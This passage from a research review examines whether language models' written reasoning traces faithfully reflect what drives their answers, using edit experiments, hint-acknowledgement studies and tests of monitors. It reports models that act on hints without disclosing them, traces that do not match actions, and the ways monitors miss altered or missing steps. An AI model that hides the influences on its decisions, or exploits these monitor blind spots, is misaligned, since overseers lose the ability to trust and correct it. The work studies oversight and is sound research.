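They suggest that the jump marks when the model finishes settling on its answer, and that the earlier text is already enough to work out that answer. To test this, they compared cuts before and after the jump in the 73 traces where both were possible. The cut before the jump made no clear difference to accuracy (−2.7 points), while the cut after it raised accuracy by 13.7 points. This supports their explanation for the text after the jump, but does not show whether the model needed the steps at the jump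 itself.

The term "hidden reasoning" may also be misleading. A model's confidence in 22 could rise sharply after it openly writes "24 − 2" but before it writes the result. The test would count this as hidden reasoning because it only checks whether the final answer has appeared in the text.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found similar signs of early commitment in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On general-knowledge questions, a probe of the model's internal values could predict the final answer long before another model could find an answer in the written reasoning. On harder science questions, the answer became detectable in the internal values and in the text at closer to the same time.

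An outside suggestion can also settle the answer early. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a suggestion, 58% of the traces had at least one consequential step. When the prompt mentioned an expert who thought the writer was not in the wrong, only 15% did. The model still wrote several paragraphs weighing both sides, but it agreed with the expert 95% of the time.

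### Creating doubt without changing the text

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Let me check" after they have reached an answer. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) studies the internal state that comes before these doubts in Qwen3-1.7B. It uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an internal state in text and the other reconstructs the state from that description.

The description ends with a prediction of what the model will write next. Vitenko replaced this prediction with one of two others, either that the model would double-check its work or that it would continue the solution. The second model then reconstructed one state from the original description and another from the edited one. Vitenko added the difference between the two states to the model's actual state at a paragraph break and let the model write 60 more tokens. The table shows how often the next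 paragraph began with doubt, using 200 breaks of each kind.

| Change to the internal state | Before an ordinary paragraph (%) | Before a paragraph starting "Wait" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 96.5 |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1 | 96.7 |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5 | 74.2 |
| Random change of the same size | 6.5 | 94.1 |

The question and the trace up to that point were the same in every row, so the text cannot explain the differences. The random changes had little effect, so disturbance alone does not explain them either. The experiment tests whether changing the model's internal state affects what it writes. Testing whether the written word "Wait" affects the answer would require adding or removing it in the trace, without directly altering the internal state, and then looking at the answer.

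It is less clear whether the model described its states accurately. On reasoning traces, the reconstructed states captured only about 30% of the variation in the real ones. Vitenko didn't test whether a generic handwritten description would work as well. When Vitenko averaged doubt edits from 35 places in one trace and added the result throughout new traces, the number of doubtful paragraphs did not clearly change.

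### Real and decorative checks

Averaging the continuation edits worked much better. Adding the average at paragraph breaks, Vitenko removed about 90% of doubtful paragraphs on two sets of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, responses became 45.8% shorter and accuracy fell by 0.8 points. On MATH-500, responses became 31.3% shorter and accuracy fell by 3.1 points overall and 8.2 points on the hardest level. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 7.0 points.

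Many of the doubts on easy problems therefore seem unnecessary, but some on hard problems may prevent errors. As a side effect of the method, the model also switched to Chinese in 37% of its responses to the competition problems, so the loss of these checks may not fully explain the fall in accuracy.

Vitenko then looked at doubts in 1,000 unaltered traces, asking the model for its answer before and after each one. In 1.8% of cases the answer changed from wrong to right, in 41% it was right both times, and in most of the rest it stayed wrong. A doubt that leaves a right answer unchanged may still prevent a later mistake, so the 41% figure does not measure how many doubts are unnecessary.

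*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* tests whether a model would use a check if it needed it. A check adds little when the earlier steps are already right, so the study alters each step's numbers twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers altered too. It then averages the sizes of the two effects on the probability of the original answer:

score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

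Steps that score 0.005 or less count as decorative. On MATH problems, these made up nearly 60% of the steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one example, the earlier steps contained altered numbers and the check was correct, but the model did not use the check and gave the wrong answer.

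The study also found that a model can be made to use checks it had ignored. Adding a particular direction to the internal values at the words of such a check led to the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases, so at least those checks contained usable information. The score is less suitable for plans and expressions of doubt. A sentence like "Wait, I should try another method" has no numbers to change, and it would mainly affect the answer through what the model writes next.

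An expression of doubt doesn't show that the model changed course. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a shift in reasoning only if the model uses a phrase that signals reconsideration and makes a material change, such as switching methods or correcting an earlier idea. This excludes a "Wait" followed by the same calculation. But this criterion is still a judgement about the text, so it can't show whether the answer depended on the change.

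Boppana and colleagues used a probe on the model's internal state and found that written doubts are often more than a stylistic habit. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations occurred almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift in the predicted answer. But the evidence was inconsistent on whether the doubts and shifts happened at the same point in the trace. The doubts may have caused the shifts, reflected them, or been more common on questions where the model was unsure.

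Checks can also matter after an answer appears settled. On 387 questions, Vitenko repeatedly interrupted Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning until it had given the same answer four times in a row. Returning that answer immediately lowered accuracy by 13.7 points compared with letting the model finish its reasoning. Ending the reasoning but letting the model write out a solution lowered it by 3.9 points. The model was right on only about 55% of the set these questions came from, so the loss would probably be smaller on easier questions. When Vitenko let the reasoning continue but steered it away from doubt, the remaining text became 75% shorter and accuracy fell by 0.3 points (95% interval −3.2 to +2.7).

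## Task difficulty and redundancy as rival explanations

Apparent differences between kinds of content may come from differences between the problems in which they appear. Jia and Mu make the strongest case for this, concluding that a task's difficulty for a given model matters about a hundred times more than the type of edit.

### Seven edits on easy and hard questions

Jia and Mu ran their main experiment on Gemma 2 9B, using questions from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They took traces that had led to correct answers and changed one step in each, either a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Then they deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The table shows how often it went on to a wrong answer, which they count as error propagation.

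| Edit | Change to the step | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | BBH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic change | Alters a number | 8.6 | – | – |
| Operation swap | Alters an operator, such as + to − | 2.6 | – | – |
| Confidence injection | Asserts a wrong answer as certain | – | 31.0 | 43.8 |
| Wrong elimination | Rules out the correct answer | – | 26.4 | 43.4 |
| Reversed logic | Flips a conclusion | – | 24.5 | 43.5 |
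| False analogy | Adds a misleading comparison | – | 20.5 | 41.3 |
| Premise contradiction | Negates a factual claim | – | 8.5 | 32.4 |
| All edits | | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |

The model's ordinary accuracy fell from 86.5% on GSM8K to 74.8% on MMLU and 57.9% on BBH, and error propagation rose in the same order. The comparison with GSM8K is weak evidence by itself, because only GSM8K received the numerical edits. But all five textual edits did more damage on BBH than on MMLU, by 13 to 24 percentage points.

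The best evidence comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, which all have the same four-option format and received the same edits. Errors propagated in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, where the model's accuracy was 93%, and in 52.2% of cases in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%.

To separate difficulty from edit type, Jia and Mu then tested the missing combinations of task and edit. They adapted the textual edits to GSM8K by writing them as assertions of a wrong number, and they made numerical edits on harder tasks. The clearest comparison uses multistep arithmetic, a BBH task.

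| Edit | GSM8K (%) | Multistep arithmetic (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9 | 64.5 | +60.6 |
| Textual | 6.5 | 18.6 | +12.1 |
| Numerical minus textual (points) | −2.6 | +45.9 | |

Finally, they fitted a logistic regression to all 28,584 of Gemma's continuations. It predicts whether an error propagates from the type of edit (numerical or textual), the difficulty of the task and the interaction between them. Difficulty has four levels: GSM8K, MMLU, most of BBH, and multistep arithmetic. The fit is measured by the deviance,

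D = −2 Σ log(probability the regression gave to the actual outcome)

which falls as the predictions improve. Of the total fall in deviance, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% to difficulty, 0.8% to edit type and 0.4% to the interaction.

### What the 98.8% figure leaves out

These shares describe only the variation that the regression explains, which is about 11% of the deviance, as estimated from the study's rates and sample sizes. The rest reflects chance and differences between individual questions and edits.

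The regression also can't show whether names, relations and negations differ, because it treats all textual edits as one type. Combining them hides large differences even among the edits that Jia and Mu used. On MMLU, confidence injection propagated 22.5 points more often than premise contradiction, a wider gap than the 18.6 points between MMLU and BBH overall.

The order in which the factors enter the regression could also be a problem, because when two factors are correlated, the share each receives depends on which goes in first. Jia and Mu checked this in an appendix, along with the effect of treating multistep arithmetic as part of BBH.

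| Version of the regression | Difficulty (%) | Edit type (%) | Interaction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit type entered first (main result) | 98.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Difficulty entered first | 96.7 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Multistep arithmetic merged with BBH | 97.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Edit type explains more when it enters the regression after difficulty than when it enters first. About half of the numerical edits were on GSM8K, the easiest set, which partly hid the difference between the two edit types until the regression accounted for difficulty. As Jia and Mu point out, difficulty still explains more than edit type in either order.

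The design has a more serious problem that changing the order can't fix. The top level of difficulty contains only the 939 numerical edits that Jia and Mu made on multistep arithmetic. The 612 textual edits on the same task must therefore be in the level below, with the rest of BBH. As a result, the regression never compares the two types of edit on multistep arithmetic and treats the high rate there as an effect of difficulty.

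A direct comparison on multistep arithmetic alone, using the published rates, shows that knowing the type of edit lowers the deviance by about 330, compared with 29.4 in the main regression. The direction of the regression's estimate is also wrong. In a version that allows for repeated questions, the coefficient for numerical edits is −0.80, plus 0.17 for each level of difficulty, so the total is negative whether the levels run from 0 to 3 or from 1 to 4. The regression therefore predicts that numerical edits do less damage than textual ones on multistep arithmetic, but they propagated 45.9 points more often.

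On two other BBH tasks, where the altered numbers were mostly irrelevant, numerical edits propagated less often than textual ones, by 3.8 points for true-or-false logic and 8.0 points for counting objects. Which type of edit propagates more often therefore depends on the task, and averaging over tasks can hide the difference.

The shares also depend on which tasks the researchers chose. Differences in difficulty between question sets can't explain the results of a study that uses only one set. Aravindan and Kejriwal used only GSM8K, and accuracy loss still varied widely with the kind of damage. Jia and Mu's results are good evidence that difficulty matters a great deal, but the 0.8% figure is not evidence that an answer depends equally on every kind of content.

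### Position and other models

Later edits had less effect partly because they leave fewer steps in which to go wrong. Errors propagated in 19.7% of cases with one or two steps remaining and 41.0% with nine or more. When Jia and Mu compared only edits with three or four steps remaining, the steady decline disappeared. The rates were 29.4% for early edits, 23.1% for middle ones and 30.6% for late ones, and the high figure for late edits came mostly from BBH.

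They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each cell below gives the model's ordinary accuracy, then its error propagation rate.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | BBH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5 / 3.9 | 74.8 / 22.3 | 57.9 / 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3 / 12.4 | 40.8 / 62.8 | 40.1 / 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 38.5 / 5.1 | 52.4 / 2.7 | 20.2 / 16.8 |

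Within each model, errors propagated more often on the sets where the model was less accurate. DeepSeek's low propagation rate on MMLU, which Jia and Mu describe as an exception, fits their definition of difficulty because DeepSeek was more accurate on MMLU than on GSM8K.

Comparisons between models fit the difficulty explanation less well. DeepSeek on GSM8K and Llama on MMLU had similar accuracy (38.5% and 40.8%), but errors propagated in 5.1% of cases for DeepSeek and 62.8% for Llama. Something other than accuracy must explain most of that gap.

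Jia and Mu suggest that training DeepSeek to reason made it more likely to check its work. A simpler possibility is that DeepSeek read the original result in the long section of private thinking it writes before its shorter, numbered solution. The edits changed only the solution, so the model could have done this if the thinking section was still in its context. For DeepSeek, Jia and Mu also kept only solutions with at least four steps, so its rates are not directly comparable with the others.

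### Which labels to trust

When Jia and Mu tried four sets of instructions for the model that labelled the continuations, the share of correct answers labelled as silent bypass rather than self-correction ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The rate of error propagation could not change, because they re-judged only the continuations that they had not already labelled as error propagation.

Better evidence comes from two people who independently labelled 500 continuations. They always agreed with each other on whether an error had propagated, and their consensus matched the study's labels on this question in 96.2% of cases. Their consensus matched the full three-way labels in only 76.0% of cases, and most of the mismatches were continuations labelled self-correction in the study that both people labelled silent bypass.

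The human labels also suggest that the BBH rate is too high. The scoring program sometimes misread a correct answer, for example by picking a stray letter "A". In a random sample, people found error propagation in 6 of 25 BBH continuations, while the study had found it in 11 of the same 25. BBH still had a higher rate than MMLU (4 of 27) and GSM8K (0 of 8), but these samples are small.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) found a similar problem in tests of whether a trace acknowledges a hint that changed the answer. Three ways of labelling the same 10,276 traces gave acknowledgement rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models under one method and seventh under another.

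Something other than the content of the edit could also cause a wrong answer. The study didn't compare its edits with harmless rewordings, an omission that matters most on hard questions. If a model gets 36% of four-option questions right, many of its correct answers may be lucky guesses that any disturbance could undo. Jia and Mu found that continuations with wrong answers reused more of the inserted words than those that bypassed the edit, which suggests that the content played some part but doesn't show how large.

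### Recoverable numbers

Difficulty may matter mainly because it limits what a model can recompute. A model that reads a wrong result in its reasoning can still work out the right one if the question is easy, but on a hard question the written result may be the only one it has.

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, tested recoverability directly by changing numbers in GPT-4's traces for word problems. In the egg example, their three kinds of error would look like this:

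- **Copied number:** "6 eggs in each" becomes "7 eggs in each", although the question gives the correct number.
- **Calculated number:** "4 × 6 = 24" becomes "4 × 6 = 26", and the trace stops there.
- **Repeated calculated number:** the trace gives 26 as the result and then uses 26 again in the next step.

The table shows how often GPT-4 still reached the correct answer.

| Questions | Copied number (%) | Calculated number (%) | Repeated calculated number (%) |
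|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 99.3 | 77.7 | 32.5 |
| ASDiv | 97.4 | 74.3 | 52.7 |
| SVAMP | 97.7 | 76.5 | 54.5 |
| GSM8K | 95.0 | 78.6 | 26.5 |

Within each row, the attribute, model and set of questions are the same, yet recovery on GSM8K falls by almost 70 points. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because only some results appear twice and less of the solution remains to be written after the repeated error. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may recover more often. Still, Kang and colleagues' results for repeated numbers in GPT-OSS-20B show the same pattern.

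### Hiding the question

Removing the question is another way to test recoverability. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained one version of a model to answer from its trace alone and another to answer from both the trace and the question (*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*). They then damaged the traces by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting off the beginning or end.

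On ARC, a set of science questions, the version that couldn't see the question lost 25.0 points more accuracy than the version that could. The extra loss was 11.2 points on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU. We would expect this if the question usually lets a model make up for damage to its reasoning trace.

On sums of 15 numbers, however, the version that could see the question did 1.5 points worse. Both versions had to answer immediately after the trace, with no room to add the original numbers again, so seeing them was little help.

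On average across the five tasks, hiding the question increased the loss from deleting tokens by 16.4 points but the loss from replacing digits by only 0.5. Perhaps the models already depended on the written digits even when the question was visible. But some traces, such as those for science questions, may have contained few digits, and the traces differed between the two versions, so this isn't a clean comparison between numbers and words.

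A model may also recover content from its own internal values. When Mehrafarin and colleagues patched values from traces that ended in a right answer, successful patches came from all over the trace. Successful patches were sparse and irregular in traces that ended in a wrong answer, so internal values are probably a less reliable source once the reasoning has gone wrong.

### Removing one step at a time

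*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* measures redundancy between steps. Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that lead to the same answer when the model sees only that step. The study combines them into one score:

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

A low score can occur even if the model needs its trace. On GSM8K, Kimi-K2.5 answered 2% of questions correctly without a trace and 96% with one, but removing a single step changed the answer only 1.4% of the time. The study calls this "scaffolding", meaning that reasoning helps but no particular step is essential.

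The study argues that redundancy can't explain the lowest scores. It reasons that if a model has *k* independent routes to an answer, removing one step disrupts at most one route, so necessity is at most 1/*k*. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% when judging whether film reviews were positive, and the study infers that it would need at least 1,000 routes. But the formula implies at most 1,000 routes, and two complete routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, because the model can always use the one that remains. GPT-5.4's sufficiency of 98.2% is also a sign of redundancy, since almost any single step led to the same answer.

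The study created four sets of 100 simple questions to test the effect of the task. In the first, a single word settles whether a review is positive. In the second, the cues conflict, as in a review that praises the story but criticises the acting. The third requires the model to combine three features, and the fourth requires it to carry out several sums in order. The table gives the necessity for each set.

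| Task | DeepSeek-V3.2 (%) | Claude Opus (%) | GPT-OSS-120B (%) | MiniMax-M2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cue | 8 | 3 | 18 | 100 |
| Conflicting cues | 28 | 35 | 30 | 99 |
| Several features | 7 | 11 | 35 | 66 |
| Sums in sequence | 18 | 7 | 43 | 98 |

Conflicting cues produced the highest necessity in DeepSeek and Claude. The study reports the same for GPT-OSS, but that model scored higher on both sums and combined features. In all three models, single steps mattered more when cues conflicted than when one cue settled the answer. This fits the redundancy explanation, because several steps about a single cue can all support the same answer, whereas a step about one of two conflicting cues may decide it.

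The effect might have been larger if the models had not been able to reread the review. After the experiment removes a step, the film-review prompts show the whole review again, and the prompts for the other tasks have the same structure. A low score may therefore mean that the missing content was still in the question. The experiment also removes whole steps, so it can't show which content within a step mattered.

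MiniMax's scores, and the high scores of some other models, may arise because many of the short replies contained no answer the study's program could read. Removing any step would then seem to change the answer. On film reviews, o4-mini's sufficiency was only 1.6%, although it could see the review and guessing between the two possible answers would have matched its original answer about half the time. On the same task, MiniMax was right at most 1% of the time when told to answer without reasoning. The study attributes such results to a real need for reasoning, but unreadable replies seem a more likely cause. Correcting an earlier error of this sort, in how the program read news categories, lowered Claude's necessity on that task from 73% to 3.5%.

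### Use, recovery and repair

These results suggest that an attribute affects the answer when the task uses it, the model can't recover it from elsewhere, and the model doesn't repair it. The model must also finish the remaining work correctly if the answer is to match the edit. For a given attribute,

flip-to-target rate = u × (1 − b) × (1 − r) × c

- *u* is the share of edits to content that the answer depends on.
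- *b* is the share of those edits that the model silently bypasses by getting the content elsewhere.
- *r* is the share of the remaining edits that the model notices and repairs.
- *c* is the share of the edits still left for which it finishes the work correctly.

Two attributes can have similar rates for different reasons. Suppose that *u* = 0.9, *b* = 0.5, *r* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.9 for numbers, which gives a rate of 28%. For directions, let *u* = 0.4, *b* = 0.1, *r* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.9, which gives 29%. The overall rates are almost equal, but when the task needs the attribute, this hypothetical model relies much more on a written direction than on a written number.

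There is some evidence for each part of the formula. Altering numbers had a large effect on multistep arithmetic but not on logic or counting, and swapping object names reduced a robot's performance most on tasks where only language specified the goal. In both cases, the effect varied with how much the model used the altered content. The copied and repeated numbers in Yee and colleagues' study differ mainly in how easily the model could recover the right value.

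Repair depends partly on how noticeable the error is. The size of a numerical change made little difference in Jia and Mu's tests, but their changes were fairly small. When Yee and colleagues added 101 instead of 1, Llama 3 70B's recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 31.7% to 79.3%. The kind of content may matter too, since Aravindan and Kejriwal observed that models often checked their work after a wrong sum but often continued without mentioning a changed unit.

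Models also differ in how well they repair errors. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares how often models trained to reason at length and ordinary instruction-following models recover from their own errors. On MATH-500, the reasoning models recovered from 40.8% of detected failures and the ordinary models from 17.8%. On a set of logic questions, though, the ordinary models recovered more often.

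Difficulty affects several parts of the formula. On a harder task, the model is less able to recover or repair the content, so an edit has more effect. But the model is also more likely to go wrong afterwards, which lowers *c*. The share of wrong answers should therefore keep rising with difficulty, while the flip-to-target rate may rise and then fall. The drop in Qwen3-1.7B's rate on longer chains of facts would fit that fall.

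Several experiments could distinguish this account from one based on difficulty alone:

- **Change copied and calculated numbers in the same hard problems.** If recoverability matters, the calculated numbers should have a larger effect even though the difficulty is the same.
- **Hide the question after the model has written a trace for an easy problem.** Edits should then have a large effect despite the low difficulty, provided that the model can still continue normally.
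- **Compare names and numbers that the model has to work out and then use.** Neither should appear in the question, and the edits should be equally hard to notice. If numbers still have a higher flip-to-target rate, the kind of content matters in its own right.

The last experiment should have the same number of edits for every combination of attribute and difficulty, so that a high rate on one task isn't mistaken for an effect of difficulty. The results should be given as percentage-point differences for each task, because a single share of explained deviance can hide effects in opposite directions.

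## What content-level differences mean for monitoring

Suppose an assistant that manages a company's shared files writes this made-up trace before acting:

> I will delete the Harlow folder to free up space. It holds 40 files, and nobody is using them.

A monitor might look at the name of the target, the number of files, the denial that anyone is using them, or the stated intention to delete. Each can mislead in a different way. The assistant could write "Harlow" and delete another folder. A wrong number in the trace would do no harm if the assistant counted the files again before acting. The denial could be false, or it could be true but have no effect on the decision. The assistant might also not do what it says it will, just as DeepThinkVLA's gripper sometimes moved the opposite way from its written plan. A monitor may be unreliable for intentions even if it has proved reliable for names.

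Typed edits show whether changing the trace would change the action, which matters if an overseer plans to correct the trace and let the model continue. They don't show how often unedited traces match what the model does, which a monitor also needs to know. For example, the assistant might choose a folder from the file list and then copy its name into the trace. Editing the name wouldn't change which folder the assistant deletes, but the unedited name would still predict it.

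Editing a trace also can't reveal what the trace leaves out. If a document in the folder had told the assistant to delete everything, no change to the two sentences above would reveal that. An experimenter would have to remove the document, see whether the assistant still deleted the folder, and check whether the original trace had mentioned the instruction.

### One average score or two separate ones

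All the numbers in this example are invented. An assistant prepares payments, and a monitor compares the payee and the amount in each trace with the invoice. To test the monitor, an overseer checks the payee in 1,000 payments and the amount in another 1,000. Each set contains 100 errors.

| Error in the payment | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payee | 95 of 100 | 5 | 9 of 900 |
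| Wrong amount | 45 of 100 | 55 | 171 of 900 |
| Both sets together | 140 of 200 | 60 | 180 of 1,800 |

Amounts cause more false alarms because the assistant sometimes writes a wrong total in its reasoning and then pays the right one. They also cause more missed errors because it sometimes writes the right total and then pays a wrong one.

An overseer who sees only the last row learns that the monitor catches 70% of errors. If they consider that good enough, they will rely on the monitor for everything, missing 60 errors and investigating 180 correct payments. Otherwise, they may abandon it and lose a check that catches 95% of wrong payees.

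With separate scores, the overseer can keep the monitor for payees and have a person check the amounts. If that person catches 90 of the 100 wrong amounts and raises 18 false alarms, the totals fall to 15 missed errors and 27 false alarms, but this requires 1,000 checks by hand.

The average also depends on the proportion of each type of error, as it does with a mixture of number and name edits. With 20 wrong payees and 180 wrong amounts, the same monitor would catch only 50% of the errors.

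### Which influences models disclose

To measure what traces leave out, researchers add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the trace acknowledges it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each question came once without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. The five hints that added text to the prompt produced the same 10,276 cases that Young used to compare labelling methods. (The sixth changed the order of the options.)

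A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, then decided whether the trace acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used for each token explained little of this variation (R² = 0.07). The table shows the rates by type of hint, both from this judge and from a second method that searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models.

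| What the hint said | Cases | Acknowledged, main judge (%) | Acknowledged, second method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| A data tag lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

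Young concludes that models disclose social pressure less often than hints that involve breaking rules. But the professor's opinion has the second-lowest disclosure rate when a judge scores the traces and the highest when a keyword search does. This is probably because the keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while the judge decides whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A trace that mentions the professor, works through the problem and then agrees with the professor could be counted by the keyword search but not by the judge. A monitor that only needs to know that the hint exists could use any trace that mentions the professor, even if the reasoning doesn't depend on the hint.

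The acknowledgement rate for the hint about the model's supposed earlier answer may also be too low. That hint changed the answer in only about 11% of runs, compared with 54% for the hint about unauthorised access. Young had no control with an irrelevant note, so some answers may have changed by chance, leaving the model no influence to acknowledge. Such chance changes would make up a larger share of the cases for a weak hint.

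A model's acknowledgment rate also varies widely with the type of hint. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3% of influential hints overall, but 96.4% of those about the grader and 24.2% of those about the professor. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest overall rate, 84.9%, but acknowledged only 16.7% of those about its supposed earlier answer. These figures are for different sources of influence, not different kinds of words in a trace, so they can't show whether names are more trustworthy than numbers.

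A monitor's usefulness also depends on which text it can read. A separate keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the private reasoning and 28.6% of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they know. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for one option, so the models had little reason to discuss the hint in the reply. Either way, a monitor that reads only the replies would miss most of these mentions.

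### Influences that pass through the trace without a mention

An influence can leave signs in a trace that never mentions it. If the professor's guess leads a model to write "24 + 2 = 26" in the egg problem, a monitor that checks the reasoning will see that the model added the cracked eggs, even though a search for mentions of the professor would find nothing.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured how much of a hint's effect occurs this way. They used three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, three sets of questions, and hints given as a professor's opinion, a data tag or black squares marking an option. At least 80% of the traces that led to the hinted answer did not mention the hint, so those traces would count as unfaithful under the usual test.

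To separate the two routes, the researchers combined questions and traces from different runs. Write *x* for the original question and *c* for its trace, and *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ for the versions with the hint. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over questions,

- Direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)
- Indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

The direct effect is the change in an answer's probability when the hint is added to the question but the original trace is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the question stays the same but the trace is replaced with the one the model wrote after seeing the hint. In a hypothetical example, the probability of answering 26 is 2% normally, 10% with the professor's note added, and 60% with the trace containing "24 + 2 = 26". The direct effect is then 8 percentage points and the indirect effect is 58.

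When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and set of questions, even though the traces did not mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger for data tags, and the indirect effect was generally larger for black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a tag reveals the answer, while the squares are less obvious, so the answer depends more on the trace.

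This is good evidence that something can influence a model's answer through a trace that doesn't mention it. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning in the trace affected the answer, because some traces may have stated the hinted answer and the model may have just copied it. The result could be more useful for monitoring if the researchers removed any stated answer before measuring the indirect effect.

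They also argue that many traces omit the hint only because they are incomplete. To test this, they sampled 128 traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint. If *n* samples switched to the hinted answer and *c* of those mentioned it, the chance is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. With the professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached about 90% at *k* = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. The rates hardly rose for the other two hints.

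But if a trace can mention the hint at all, the chance of at least one mention rises with *k*, the number of traces sampled. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would give about a 90% chance of at least one mention. Sampling more traces also doesn't let any single trace run longer, so the result is little evidence of whether length limits caused the omissions. Still, an overseer who can rerun a suspicious request 16 times may find an influence that the first trace left out, at least for some models and hints.

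### Whether a monitor notices a changed step

A monitor can also fail when the evidence is in the trace. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested three models as judges on 450 correct solutions to competition mathematics problems, after another model had rewritten one step in each so that it no longer followed from the steps before it. When shown the earlier steps and the altered one, GPT-4.1 detected 82.7% of the errors, o4-mini 92.0% and DeepSeek-V3.1 94.7%. DeepSeek's lead is misleading because it also rejected 29.6% of the original, correct steps, compared with 10.4% for o4-mini.

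The table breaks down o4-mini's results by how much the step changed. The intervals are Wilson intervals calculated from the published counts.

| Change to the step | Steps | Detected (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a number | 130 | 93.1 | 87 to 96 |
| An operator, such as + to − | 117 | 94.9 | 89 to 98 |
| Minor rewrite | 161 | 91.3 | 86 to 95 |
| Moderate rewrite | 37 | 81.1 | 66 to 91 |
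| Major rewrite | 5 | 100.0 | 57 to 100 |

Only the first two rows resemble typed edits, and their rates are almost the same. The lowest and highest rates, 81% and 100%, come from the two smallest groups. No row isolates names, spatial relations or negations.

However, the kind of content may affect whether an altered step is caught. Mathematical symbols made up a larger share of the altered steps that o4-mini caught (0.235 on average) than of those it missed (0.139). The missed steps more often contained procedural words such as "let" and "substitute". An equation may be easier to check against earlier lines than a sentence about what to do next. If so, testing a monitor mainly on arithmetic would overstate how well it judges plans.

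Reading whole solutions was harder. When o4-mini had to find the altered step itself, it reported an error in 94.2% of the altered solutions and 40.4% of the unaltered ones. It identified the right step in only 68.0% of the altered solutions. If one trace in 100 contained an error and these rates held, only about 2% of the monitor's alarms would be correct. The other two judges raised even more false alarms.

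Judges were also poor at noticing missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution and asked judges to score its completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the judges' average scores ranged from 2.9 to 3.3, compared with a reference average of 2.2 from GPT-4.1, which could see which steps were missing. The reference score comes from a model rather than people, but it is plausible that the judges scored too high, since a shortened solution can still read smoothly.

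These rates measure how often a judge notices an error, not how often the error would have changed the answer. A monitor could detect every altered number without being able to identify which ones the model would use. Du and colleagues found that untrained models were poor at identifying the steps that mattered.

### How much to trust a trace

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue against treating a trace as an explanation without further checks. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought presented them as a way to understand a model's decisions. The share was higher in medicine (16 of 42) and autonomous systems (17 of 27). In one of their hypothetical cases, a car's vision system registers a cyclist but classifies it as a road sign, and the trace reports no obstacles. Engineers who believe the trace would look for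 the fault in the wrong place.

Barez and colleagues require a faithful trace to contain correct reasoning, include what was relevant to the decision, and contain statements that the answer depends on. They propose testing the last requirement by negating a statement and considering it irrelevant if the answer stays the same. As their own account of redundancy shows, this test is too strict, because a model might use a statement but still reach the same answer another way when the statement is negated.

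They still accept that a trace gives partial transparency if its steps affect the answer, even if it omits other causes. They also recommend continuing to use traces for communication.

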